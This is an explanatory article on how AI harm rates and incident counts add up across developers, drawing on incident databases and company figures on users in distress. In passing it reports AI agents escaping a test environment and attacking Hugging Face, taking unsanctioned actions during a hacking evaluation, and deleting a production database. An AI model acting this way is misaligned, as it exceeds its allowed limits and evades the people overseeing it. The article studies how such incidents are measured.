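# Harm rates and incident totals: how AI safety results add up across deployments, and what that means for comparing developers

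## Quantities that add and quantities that do not

Two kinds of figure describe how safely an AI system behaves in use. A total counts bad results over some period, such as the harmful answers a chatbot gave in a month. A rate divides that count by the amount of use. Totals grow with use but rates need not, so the two can rank the same companies in opposite orders. Adding two companies' totals gives their joint total, but adding their rates gives no useful figure.

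In an invented example, Developer A answers 1 billion queries a day, and 2 answers in every million are harmful. Developer B answers 20 million queries a day, and 10 answers in every million are harmful.

| | Queries per day | Harmful outputs per day | Harmful outputs per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1,000,000,000 | 2,000 | 2 |
| Developer B | 20,000,000 | 200 | 10 |
| A and B together | 1,020,000,000 | 2,200 | about 2.16 |

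Company A produces ten times as many harmful outputs as Company B, but its rate is one fifth of B's. The totals measure how much harmful material each company puts into the world. For someone about to ask a single question, the rates are more useful, provided the two companies receive similar questions. If B's rate stayed the same, B would match A's daily total at 200 million queries a day, a fifth of A's traffic.

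### Outputs, incidents and exposure

A *harmful output* is a single model response that breaks a stated safety standard, whether or not it hurts anyone. An *incident* is an event in the world that implicates an AI system in harm or near harm. This definition follows the AI Incident Database, a public archive of such events. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors that a wrong chatbot answer nobody relies on is usually not an incident. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops just before the victim sends the money is an incident, because it counts as near harm. Other monitors classify events differently. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has a separate category, the AI hazard, for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

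One incident may involve a single harmful output, thousands of them, or none. The figures for A and B count outputs, so the number of people harmed cannot be determined from them.

*Exposure* is the number of opportunities for harm, counted in a stated unit such as queries, conversations, users or miles. The *harm rate* is the number of harmful outputs divided by exposure, per query unless another unit is named. A *subsystem* is any part of a deployment, such as a product, model version, region, month or developer.

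Exposure is the figure most often missing. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) take US crash reports for automated vehicles as their main case. Federal rules require companies to report qualifying crashes, but the counts come without the miles driven, and a company whose vehicles drive more has more chances to crash. They reason that an AI model with more users can likewise accumulate more failures without being less reliable.

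Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated both quantities for conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the number of these conversations, their measure of exposure, rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Harmful conversations, in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The total therefore grew about 1.7-fold while the rate fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough, and rest largely on figures that OpenAI published about its own users and models, extrapolated to all chatbots. When the researchers simulated their uncertainties, only 58.6% of the weight fell on "more exposure, less harm per exposure".

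Driverless cars in California seem to be a similar case, but the evidence is weaker. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), monthly incident counts drifted slightly upwards (p = 0.775) while incidents per million miles drifted downwards (p = 0.274), but neither trend was statistically significant. The trends also cover different periods, since the counts run from 2014 to 2025 and the mileage only from December 2020 to November 2024.

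### Extensive and intensive quantities

Chemists and physicists have long distinguished extensive quantities from intensive ones. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which standardises chemical vocabulary, defines an extensive quantity as one "whose magnitude is additive for subsystems" (*extensive quantity*, 2025) and an intensive quantity as one whose magnitude is "independent of the extent of the system" (*intensive quantity*, 2014). Mass and volume are extensive. Density, which is mass divided by volume, is intensive, so a drop of water and a tankful have the same density at the same temperature and pressure.

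The chemist Otto Redlich traced the history of the terms "extensive" and "intensive" in a short polemic, *Intensive and Extensive Properties* (1969). Georg Helm wrote of "extensities" and "intensities" in 1898, but he meant the two factors that make up work in physics, generalised coordinates and generalised forces. Richard Tolman introduced the present terms in 1917, apparently unaware of Helm's usage. According to *The Semantics of Extensive Quantities within Geographic Information*, by Top, Scheider and colleagues, Tolman counted only length, time interval, mass, electric charge and entropy as extensive, and treated everything derived from them as intensive. Later usage is broader, and volume now counts as extensive.

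A simple test distinguishes extensive from intensive quantities. If k identical copies of a system replace the original, an extensive quantity becomes k times as large and an intensive one stays the same. *Extensive and Intensive Variables*, a LibreTexts chemistry textbook page, uses this test with k = 2 and illustrates the distinction with two flasks of water, both at 298 kelvin. When 10 cubic centimetres from one flask are poured into the 5 in the other, the volume becomes 15 cubic centimetres and the temperature stays at 298 kelvin.

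If a second developer identical to Developer A operated alongside it, the two would together answer 2 billion queries a day and produce 4,000 harmful outputs, which is still 2 per million queries. The numbers of queries and harmful outputs are extensive quantities, and the harm rate is intensive.

The rate passes because it is a ratio of two extensive quantities. Let H stand for harmful outputs and E for exposure. With k copies, H becomes kH and E becomes kE, so

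kH / kE = H / E

and k drops out. Density passes the test for the same reason. The cancellation needs the same k above and below the line, however. If doubling the number of queries more than doubled the harmful outputs, the rate would rise with size and would no longer be intensive.

For this reason, Top and colleagues treat "extensive" as a relation, in which one quantity is extensive *with respect to* another. The cost of renting cars is extensive with respect to days, kilometres and number of cars. The number of harmful outputs may be extensive with respect to queries but not with respect to users, if new users each ask fewer questions than early adopters did.

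### Combining rates

Suppose a deployment has several subsystems that share no queries. Subsystem i has exposure Eᵢ and harmful outputs Hᵢ, so its rate is rᵢ = Hᵢ / Eᵢ. Outputs and exposures both add, which gives the rate of the whole:

r = (H₁ + H₂ + …) / (E₁ + E₂ + …)

Since Hᵢ = rᵢEᵢ, this is the same as

r = (r₁E₁ + r₂E₂ + …) / (E₁ + E₂ + …)

The overall rate is the mean of the subsystems' rates, weighted by each subsystem's share of the exposure. A handles 1,000 of every 1,020 queries, so its weight is about 0.980 and B's is about 0.020. The overall rate is therefore 0.980 × 2 + 0.020 × 10, or about 2.16 per million, which matches 2,200 harmful outputs in 1.02 billion queries.

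Adding or averaging the two companies' rates gives the wrong joint rate. Adding them gives 12 per million, which repeats the mistake of the 596-kelvin flask. That result is impossible because it is higher than either company's rate, and a weighted mean always lies between the lowest and highest rates that go into it. Averaging them weights B's 20 million queries the same as A's billion and gives 6. This error is harder to notice because 6 lies within that range. The figure of 6 would be correct if B also answered a billion queries a day. The joint rate would then nearly triple, from 2.16 to 6, even though neither company's own rate had changed.

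The same arithmetic applies to time periods. Over 2024 and 2025 together, the estimates from Mengesha and colleagues add up to 6.4 million harmful conversations out of 16 million, or 40%. The plain average of the two yearly rates is about 47%, because it weights the years equally even though 2025 had three times as many conversations.

Epidemiologists have long used this rule. In *Crude, Adjusted, and Standardized Rates*, Miettinen describes a population's overall death rate as an average of the rates in its groups, weighted by group size. Size depends on both the number of people and how long they are followed. In one of his examples, 14,000 deaths over five years in a population averaging 556,100 people give a rate of 5.0 per thousand person-years, where one person-year is one person followed for one year.

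Rates alone are therefore not enough to calculate a joint rate. If A and B published only "2 per million" and "10 per million", an outsider would know that the joint rate was between 2 and 10 per million, but would need at least the ratio of their exposures to narrow it further.

### Quantities that are neither

Some well-defined quantities neither double nor stay the same when a system doubles, so they are neither extensive nor intensive. Redlich's example is the square root of volume, which grows by a factor of about 1.41. The inverse of volume halves. The radius of a sphere, an example in LibreTexts' *Thermodynamic Quantities*, grows as the cube root of the amount of material, so doubling the material increases the radius by about 26%. Redlich concluded that scientists keep to extensive and intensive quantities for convenience, not out of physical necessity.

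Safety statistics include a quantity similar to Redlich's square root. If harmful outputs occur independently of one another, their daily number typically varies by roughly the square root of the expected count. That is about 45 for A, 14 for B, and 47 for the two together, whereas adding the separate figures would give 59. An analyst who adds margins of error as if they were counts will therefore overstate the uncertainty of the total.

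Road traffic shows that even an ordinary count can fail the test when the copies are not real copies. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) fitted a statistical model to crashes on Ohio's roads from 2013 to 2025. In every class of road, crashes rose less than in proportion to traffic, with exponents between 0.49 and 0.70. At those exponents, a road with twice the traffic of an otherwise similar one has about 40% to 62% more crashes, and so 19% to 30% fewer per vehicle. One explanation in the road-safety literature is that gaps between vehicles shrink as traffic increases, and drivers adjust. Comparing crashes per vehicle on a busy road and a quiet one would then partly be comparing their traffic.

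Yet Ohio's crashes do add, because the total for two separate roads is the crashes on one plus the crashes on the other, however busy either road is. In *When is a quantity additive, and when is it extensive?*, Touchette calls a quantity additive if its value for the whole is the sum of its values for the parts, and extensive if its value per part settles to a constant as the number of parts grows. Touchette shows that neither property guarantees the other. IUPAC defines "extensive" the way Touchette defines "additive". For identical, independent copies the difference vanishes, because adding k equal amounts is the same as multiplying one of them by k. Adding cars to a road does not create a second copy of the road, so crashes need not rise in proportion to traffic.

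Physical definitions of an extensive quantity differ on whether the parts must be independent. IUPAC's *Green Book* of 2007, as quoted by Top and colleagues, calls a quantity extensive if it is additive for "independent, non-interacting subsystems". Decades earlier, Redlich had insisted that interaction between the parts is irrelevant. Redlich's view is enough for harmful outputs that have already happened. A's 2,000 and B's 200 add up to 2,200 even if their failures were related, as long as no output is counted twice. A forecast needs the stricter condition, because predicting that A will produce 4,000 harmful outputs a day when it reaches 2 billion queries assumes that the second billion will behave like a separate copy of the first.

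Whether a quantity adds can even depend on how the parts are connected. Redlich gave the example of two battery cells, where only the charges add if the cells are connected in parallel and only the voltages add if they are connected end to end. An AI company can face the same problem with a chatbot and a filter that screens the chatbot's answers. Both handle the same queries, so adding their query counts would double the exposure and halve the apparent harm rate.

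A's rate of 2 per million may not hold at twice the traffic. New users may bring a different mix of questions, and one faulty update can affect every query at once. These problems don't arise when a second kilogram of brass is set beside the first, because it is the same metal and neither block affects the other. A's rate should therefore be checked against A's own records as the deployment grows.

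## What has to be true before incident counts can be added

Developer A's 2,000 daily harmful outputs and Developer B's 200 add up to 2,200 only if both companies define a harmful output the same way, their products do not overlap, and each company counts every output once.

Suppose A counts only answers that a human reviewer has confirmed as harmful, while B counts everything that an automatic filter flags. The counts still add up to 2,200, but that total doesn't fit either company's definition of a harmful output. To get a total that does fit one definition, someone would have to go back to the answers and apply the same standard to all of them.

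Overlap has an exact correction. Suppose part of B's product runs on A's model, and 50 harmful outputs appear in both companies' logs. For any two collections X and Y,

|X or Y| = |X| + |Y| − |X and Y|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". Adding |X| and |Y| counts the shared items twice, so the last term takes them away once. For A and B the joint total is 2,000 + 200 − 50 = 2,150. An outsider who did not know the size of the overlap could still say that the total lay between 2,000 (if A's log contained all of B's harmful outputs) and 2,200 (if it contained none).

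The formula cannot correct for repeats within a single log. If a user complains three times about one answer and A records three harmful outputs, A's count is too high even before B's is added. Real data can have either problem. OpenAI's categories of users in mental distress overlap, so adding them would count some users more than once, and the US road regulator can receive several reports about one crash.

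A harm that continues for several years can also be counted more than once. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. If editors count every harm that was ongoing in a given year, one that lasts four years is included in four yearly totals. If they count harms only in the year they began, it is included in one.

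Counting incidents by when they began requires knowing their start dates. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to US investors in *Whose Risks Count?*. They could date 1,036 of the incidents by when the harm began. For the other 865, they had to use the date under which a database listed the incident. Their conclusions held with either kind of date, but a yearly series that mixes the two may put some incidents in the wrong year.

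### From news reports to entries

Researchers usually draw on three public collections that define incidents differently: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, and the AIAAIC Repository, which covers incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. AIAAIC's definition of an incident covers a public event that "causes or potentially causes harm" (quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). An event that AIAAIC counts as an incident could therefore be only a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and the OECD's monitor lists both.

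Human editors at the AI Incident Database review submissions, most of which are news reports. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that all reports about an event share one incident number. The editors also group repeated failures. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) define a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as a known one. Their hypothetical example is a facial recognition system that misidentifies many people at a checkpoint. Separate entries for each mistake would soon overwhelm the editors, so they record later mistakes as variants of the first. A system can therefore fail in the same way thousands of times and add only one entry to the count.

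The OECD's process is automatic. A news service clusters articles that seem to describe the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Software then finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a language model checks whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry. The monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event". An event that stays in the news for weeks can therefore produce several entries.

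Each entry adds one to the total, though entries vary enormously in size. On the AI Incident Database's *Software developers* page, one entry covers an AI agent that reportedly deleted a single engineer's production database. Another covers AI coding agents that reportedly published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. A third covers 31,088 passwords, keys and similar secrets that researchers found in public code repositories.

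Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched the AI Incident Database for harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. They estimated that the 2024 entries represented two cases and the 2025 entries between 10,014 and 110,025. Two of the 2025 entries accounted for nearly all of that increase. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms. The increase therefore reflects what OpenAI and the assessors chose to publish in 2025 and doesn't measure how much the harm grew.

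The researchers found the opposite problem in the OECD's monitor. It contained 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and entries that described a general tendency.

Weighting each entry by the severity of the harm doesn't solve the problem of size, because people don't agree well enough on severity. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Ten incidents are a small sample, but the result gives little support for adding up severity scores.

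Pooling databases reintroduces duplicates. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) combined 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD, and kept events that appeared in more than one. The duplicates matter little for the paper's purpose, which was to classify how people respond to incidents. But the total of 9,705 counts entries, and if no database listed an event twice, the number of distinct events would be between 7,027 and 9,705. The OECD's monitor does list some events more than once, so the number could be lower still.

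Allmendinger and colleagues merged duplicate records from three databases before adding up the incidents. They screened the OECD's reports for actual harm, grouped records of the same event across the databases, and treated later lawsuits and investigations as part of the original incident. That left 2,872 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and 6,129 that came only from the OECD. These two groups don't overlap, so they can be added, for a total of 9,001.

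### One entry, two developers

In July 2026, AI agents reportedly took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing their hacking abilities. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The AI Incident Database records all 19 actions as one incident, Incident 1633, and lists both companies as developers.

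The entry adds one to the database's total, one to Anthropic's count and one to OpenAI's. Each figure is correct, but adding the two developers' counts together includes the incident twice. If a database held 100 incidents, 15 naming two developers and the rest naming one, the developers' counts would sum to 115 even with no duplicate entries, and their shares of the database's total would sum to 115%.

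Splitting each incident among the companies involved makes their counts add up to the total number of incidents again. For Incident 1633, an equal split gives Anthropic and OpenAI half an incident each. A split by number of actions gives Anthropic 17/19, or about 0.89, and OpenAI about 0.11. Allmendinger and colleagues use a third rule, which divides an incident equally among the organisations that deployed the system, and among the providers only if no deployer is known. Under that rule the whole incident would be assigned to the AI Security Institute, which was running the agents. The shares add up to one under all three rules, so additivity alone is not a reason to prefer any of them. The choice depends on whether the comparison is about who built the system, who used it, or how often each model misbehaved.

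### One incident or 700?

The break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how much a count can depend on the unit chosen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* is a single entry with 12 reports attached, while the OECD's monitor has at least seven entries for the same break-in. The earliest, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), is dated 20 July, a day before OpenAI publicly attributed the activity to its own models. Later entries give different dates for the break-in itself: OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) places it on 11 to 13 July, and OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) on 22 July. Software that compares summaries could easily mistake these accounts for separate events.

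The monitor also lists a consequence of the break-in separately, in OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). The opposite error appears in OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), which combines events involving models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic into one entry.

Seven entries for one break-in are too many, but the right number is not obviously one. It depends on whether we count break-ins, agents, platforms or logged events. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found in August that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, where earlier accounts had assumed one or two. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms*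 (2026) reports that the models breached four platforms besides Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events in the attackers' log.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Break-in as a whole | 1 |
| Platforms breached | 5 |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Events in the log | more than 17,000 |

The case for counting one incident is that the agents came from one company and attacked the same target during one evaluation. Under McGregor and colleagues' definition, the second agent's attack would be at most a variant of the first. Counting one incident also keeps the total steadier. A database that counted agents would have raised its figure at the end of August from one or two to about 700, although no further attack had taken place.

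On the other hand, counting the break-in as one incident gives it the same weight as the engineer's deleted database. That count also can't be used to work out how often agents misbehave. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reported that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board and 700 of them joined the attack. That is 58%, a share that can be calculated only by counting agents in both the numerator and the denominator. The share among all the agents OpenAI was running, including those that didn't use the board, could be much lower.

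The break-in is better counted as one incident in a total, with the number of agents recorded beside it, and as 700 in a rate per agent. A total that mixes the two kinds of count is misleading. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025. If its editors had entered the break-in as 700 incidents, a single week in July would have had almost twice as many incidents as all of 2025. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, sensibly defines its counting unit and makes no claims about how common such failures are.

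### Recorded and true counts

Even a database with one definition, no overlaps and no duplicates would hold only the incidents that someone noticed and reported. In the simplest model,

recorded incidents = true incidents × chance of detection × chance of reporting

where the last chance applies only to incidents that someone has detected. Suppose that in one year A's systems cause 500 incidents and B's cause 100, but B monitors its products more closely and publishes more of what it finds.

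| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| True incidents | 500 | 100 |
| Chance of detection | 10% | 60% |
| Chance of reporting, once detected | 20% | 50% |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 30 |

B causes fewer incidents than A but has more on record. If A improved its monitoring until it also detected 60% of its incidents, its record would rise from 10 to 60. A newspaper might report a sixfold increase in incidents, even though A's systems had become no more harmful.

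The recorded counts of 10 and 30 still add up to 40, but 600 incidents occurred, and the developer with more recorded incidents actually had fewer. If the product of the two chances were the same for both companies, the recorded ratio would be right even though the totals were far too low. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they compare one period with the next, assuming that a stable bias cancels out. That assumption is harder to defend when comparing companies.

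One reason is that companies have little to gain from reporting. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that fear of lawsuits discourages companies from keeping records of harm, because a claimant's lawyers may obtain them. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, adds that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports only for the most serious or safety-critical cases. Allmendinger and colleagues found that, of the 1,901 incidents, companies had reported 33 (1.7%) in their US securities filings. Companies can also disclose incidents elsewhere. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published accounts of the July break-in, which are among the reports attached to Incident 1604. If a company that disclosed less had a similar event, it might not have been recorded against that company.

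The model leaves out at least two things. The chances differ by type of incident, since a fatal crash is much more likely to reach a newspaper than a bad answer about tax. Some recorded incidents may also not be genuine, because the AI Incident Database collects allegations. One entry attributes a flood of malicious software packages to OpenAI agents, although OpenAI had not verified that its agents uploaded them and the package registry could not confirm that an AI had written them.

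### The newest totals and developer shares

The AI Index reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. Yearly figures had stayed below 100 until 2022. The counts come from the AI Incident Database. Its editors recorded more incidents, which could be because AI systems caused harm more often, more people used them, or more people were looking for incidents.

The search for incidents has changed. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 109 entries that the database added between February and April 2026. Many concern older events, including fake medical advertisements from 2024, because Atherton had been searching news sources in the Balkans and southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. The total for a past year can therefore grow long after that year ends. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*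 (2025) warns that its figures may differ from the latest ones for this reason.

April's last entry was number 1470, and by December the numbers had reached at least 1846. The editors therefore assigned about 50 numbers a month after April, compared with about 36 a month from February to April. These rates measure how fast the editors add entries, and the year an incident happened can't be determined from its number.

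The OECD's figures are larger. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, and its monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards as of September. The pooled total of 9,001 is about half that, even though it draws on two more databases, partly because Allmendinger and colleagues removed reports without actual harm and merged duplicates. The OECD also observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which may only mean that journalists are writing more about AI.

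Figures for each developer's share of incidents usually come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker, which uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. The initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker now covers 1,600 incidents. Its *Alleged Developers* page lists OpenAI with the largest share, at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%. The developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents.

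The page describes the base for OpenAI's 14% as incidents since 2015 whose developer was among the ten most frequently reported, so the figure may not be a share of all incidents. If those ten were all named companies, the eight ranked below Meta would have to average about 9.5% each, nearly as much as Meta. More likely, "unknown" is one of the ten, in which case OpenAI would account for roughly a quarter of the incidents with a known developer.

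OpenAI's lead over Meta is only four percentage points, and the unknown group is more than ten times that size. If the share of unknown cases involving Meta's systems were ten percentage points higher than the share involving OpenAI's, the order would reverse. There is also no reason to think that the unknown cases divide in the same proportions as the known ones. Atherton told TIME that Meta gets implicated when scams circulate on Facebook or Instagram, and in such cases the company that built the tool used for the scam may never be identified.

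The ranking of developers changes with the database and the rule for assigning incidents. Alphabet comes ahead of OpenAI in the pooled data of Allmendinger and colleagues, which link an incident to a company that either provided or deployed the system. They also caution that databases built on media coverage over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The shares show which developers appear most often in these public records. They cannot establish which developer causes the most incidents, still less which has the highest harm rate, because neither dataset measures how much people use each company's systems.

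## Choosing the unit of exposure

Comparing harm rates requires a common unit of use, even if every developer publishes how much people use its systems. Use can be measured in messages, conversations, weekly users or decisions, and the same harmful outputs give a different rate for each. Developer A's rate of 2 per million is per query, but the share of its users who see a harmful output in a given week also depends on how many queries they send.

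### From queries to users

Let p be the chance that a query gets a harmful answer, and let k be the number of queries a user sends. The chance that one answer is harmless is 1 − p. If p is the same for every query and the answers are independent, the chance that all k answers are harmless is (1 − p)^k. The chance of meeting at least one harmful output is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

When kp is small, the result is very close to kp. A user who sends A 200 queries in a week has a chance of about 200 × 2 per million, or 400 per million (1 in 2,500). The shortcut fails for very heavy use. After a million queries, kp would be 2, which is impossible for a probability, while the full formula gives 86%.

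Suppose that A's users send 200 queries a week each and B's users send 20.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per week | 7 billion | 140 million |
| Queries per user per week | 200 | 20 |
| Weekly users | 35 million | 7 million |
| Harmful outputs per million queries | 2 | 10 |
| Users who meet a harmful output, per million weekly users | about 400 | about 200 |

A *user-week* is one person using a product for one week. A's rate is a fifth of B's per query but twice B's per user-week, because A's users each send ten times as many queries a week.

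A is still the safer choice for someone deciding between the two, provided both companies' rates apply to that person's questions. At 50 queries a week, the chance of getting a harmful output that week would be 100 per million with A and 500 per million with B. A is also safer at any other number of queries, as long as the number is the same for both. The rate per user-week depends on both how reliable a system is and how much its customers use it, so it is useful for estimating how many people a company's failures reach but misleading as a measure of the system itself.

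The harm rate per user can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If A's users went from 200 queries a week to 300, the share who encountered a harmful output would rise from 400 to 600 per million, even if the rate per query stayed the same.

Conversations raise the same problem, because long ones contain more chances to fail. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues, and flagged a conversation for a cue if any of its messages contained it. They warn that this rule can produce more false positives in long conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of messages would wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones.

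### When harm clusters in a few users

The formula uses the same risk per query for every user, but somebody in a mental health crisis faces a different risk from somebody asking for recipes. Suppose A's 14,000 harmful outputs in a week all went to 1,400 people, ten each. The rate would still be 2 per million queries, but only 40 users per million would have received a harmful output, a tenth of the 400 that the formula gives.

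The formula's possible error can be calculated. If everyone sends k queries, each affected user receives between one and k harmful outputs, so the share of users affected must lie between p and kp. For A, that is between 2 and 400 per million. When harms are rare, the formula's answer is just below the upper limit. The true share depends on how the harmful outputs are spread among users, which can't be worked out from the rate per query.

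Phang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found a related kind of clustering. They ran classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and compared very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. Most people used ChatGPT in fairly neutral or practical ways, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues. These cues are not harmful outputs, but if a model handles emotional conversations worse than practical ones, its failures will mostly affect the same small group.

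### OpenAI's figures for users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates how common three kinds of warning sign are, both as a share of weekly users and as a share of messages. Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive said ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). The last column of the table below shows the user shares multiplied by 800 million.

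| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common per user as per message. Both rates are correct, but a headline writer trying to alarm readers would report the per-user rate, while a company trying to reassure them would report the per-message rate.

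We can check these pairs of figures against the formula. A study by researchers at Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, summarised in United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 2.5 billion messages a day from 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, or 25 messages per user per week. If 0.01% of messages showed signs of psychosis or mania and they were spread evenly, about 0.25% of users would send at least one in a week. OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so these messages are concentrated among fewer users, who send about 3.6 each. The calculation assumes that one such message is enough to count the user, and it combines data from slightly different months. Still, the two shares would fit the formula only if people averaged about seven messages a week, far below 25. For emotional attachment, the formula gives 0.75% of users and OpenAI found 0.15%.

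The suicide figures can't be used in this way because part of the gap between them comes from their definitions. The user figure (0.15%) covers only explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure (0.05%) also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

All of these figures describe the state users appear to be in, so they measure exposure. A message that suggests mania may still get an excellent reply, with no harmful output. OpenAI also reports that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in the three areas. Without knowing what share fell short before, nobody outside the company can convert that reduction into a number of bad responses.

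Detection is also difficult at such low rates. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases, and that small differences in how it measures can change the results significantly.

The three groups add up to 2.96 million, but they overlap, so the number of different people could be as low as 1.2 million if the largest group contained everyone in the others. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* refers to "millions of people" a week whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. Together, those two groups contain between 1.2 million and 2.4 million people, so "millions" is right only if fewer than about 400,000 people are in both.

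Adding weekly users across a year doesn't give the number of different users either, because one person may appear in many weeks. It gives user-weeks, which are extensive and so can be added. Fifty-two weeks at 1.2 million make about 62 million user-weeks with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These could come from anywhere between 1.2 million people, if the same people showed such signs every week, and 62 million, if nobody showed them in more than one week. Finding the true number would require following the same accounts from week to week.

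### Anthropic's figures per conversation

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) used the conversation as its unit of exposure. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. A small model first removed conversations where this was hardly relevant, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of reality distortion, Claude might confirm a delusion or supply invented information.

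Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential harm at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief or acted on one, and found them in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100. They think this is probably a lower bound, because people who are harmed may never come back to tell Claude.

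The severe rate is sensitive to where raters set the boundary between moderate and severe. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this counted a conversation that a person called moderate and Claude called severe as agreement. Moderate reality distortion was about five times as common as severe. If Claude had rated a fifth of those moderate conversations as severe, the severe rate would have doubled.

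Anthropic's rate of 1 in 1,300, or 0.076%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania only by coincidence. OpenAI's figure is the share of *users* who show certain symptoms in a week, however well ChatGPT responds. Anthropic measured how many *conversations* included behaviour by Claude that could distort what a user believes, whether or not the user has any symptoms. The closest measure in Anthropic's study to OpenAI's is severe user vulnerability, which appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, but that category includes many kinds of crisis and is also counted per conversation rather than per user.

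Converting the units would not solve this, and the conversion is very imprecise. If Claude's users averaged ten conversations a week, the share affected in a week could be anywhere from about 0.076% to 0.76%, depending on how often the severe cases involved the same users. Converting to messages is harder still, because there may be no single bad message to count. Anthropic points out that disempowerment can build up over many exchanges, and that safeguards that check each exchange separately may miss it.

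Sharma and colleagues estimate that 76,000 conversations a day involve severe reality distortion potential. They apply a rate measured on Claude to an assumed 100 million conversations a day, which they call conservative because ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. The assumed traffic is therefore closer to ChatGPT's. At 10 million conversations a day, the same rate would give 7,600. The study can't provide a total for Claude because that would require Claude's own number of conversations.

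### Choosing a denominator

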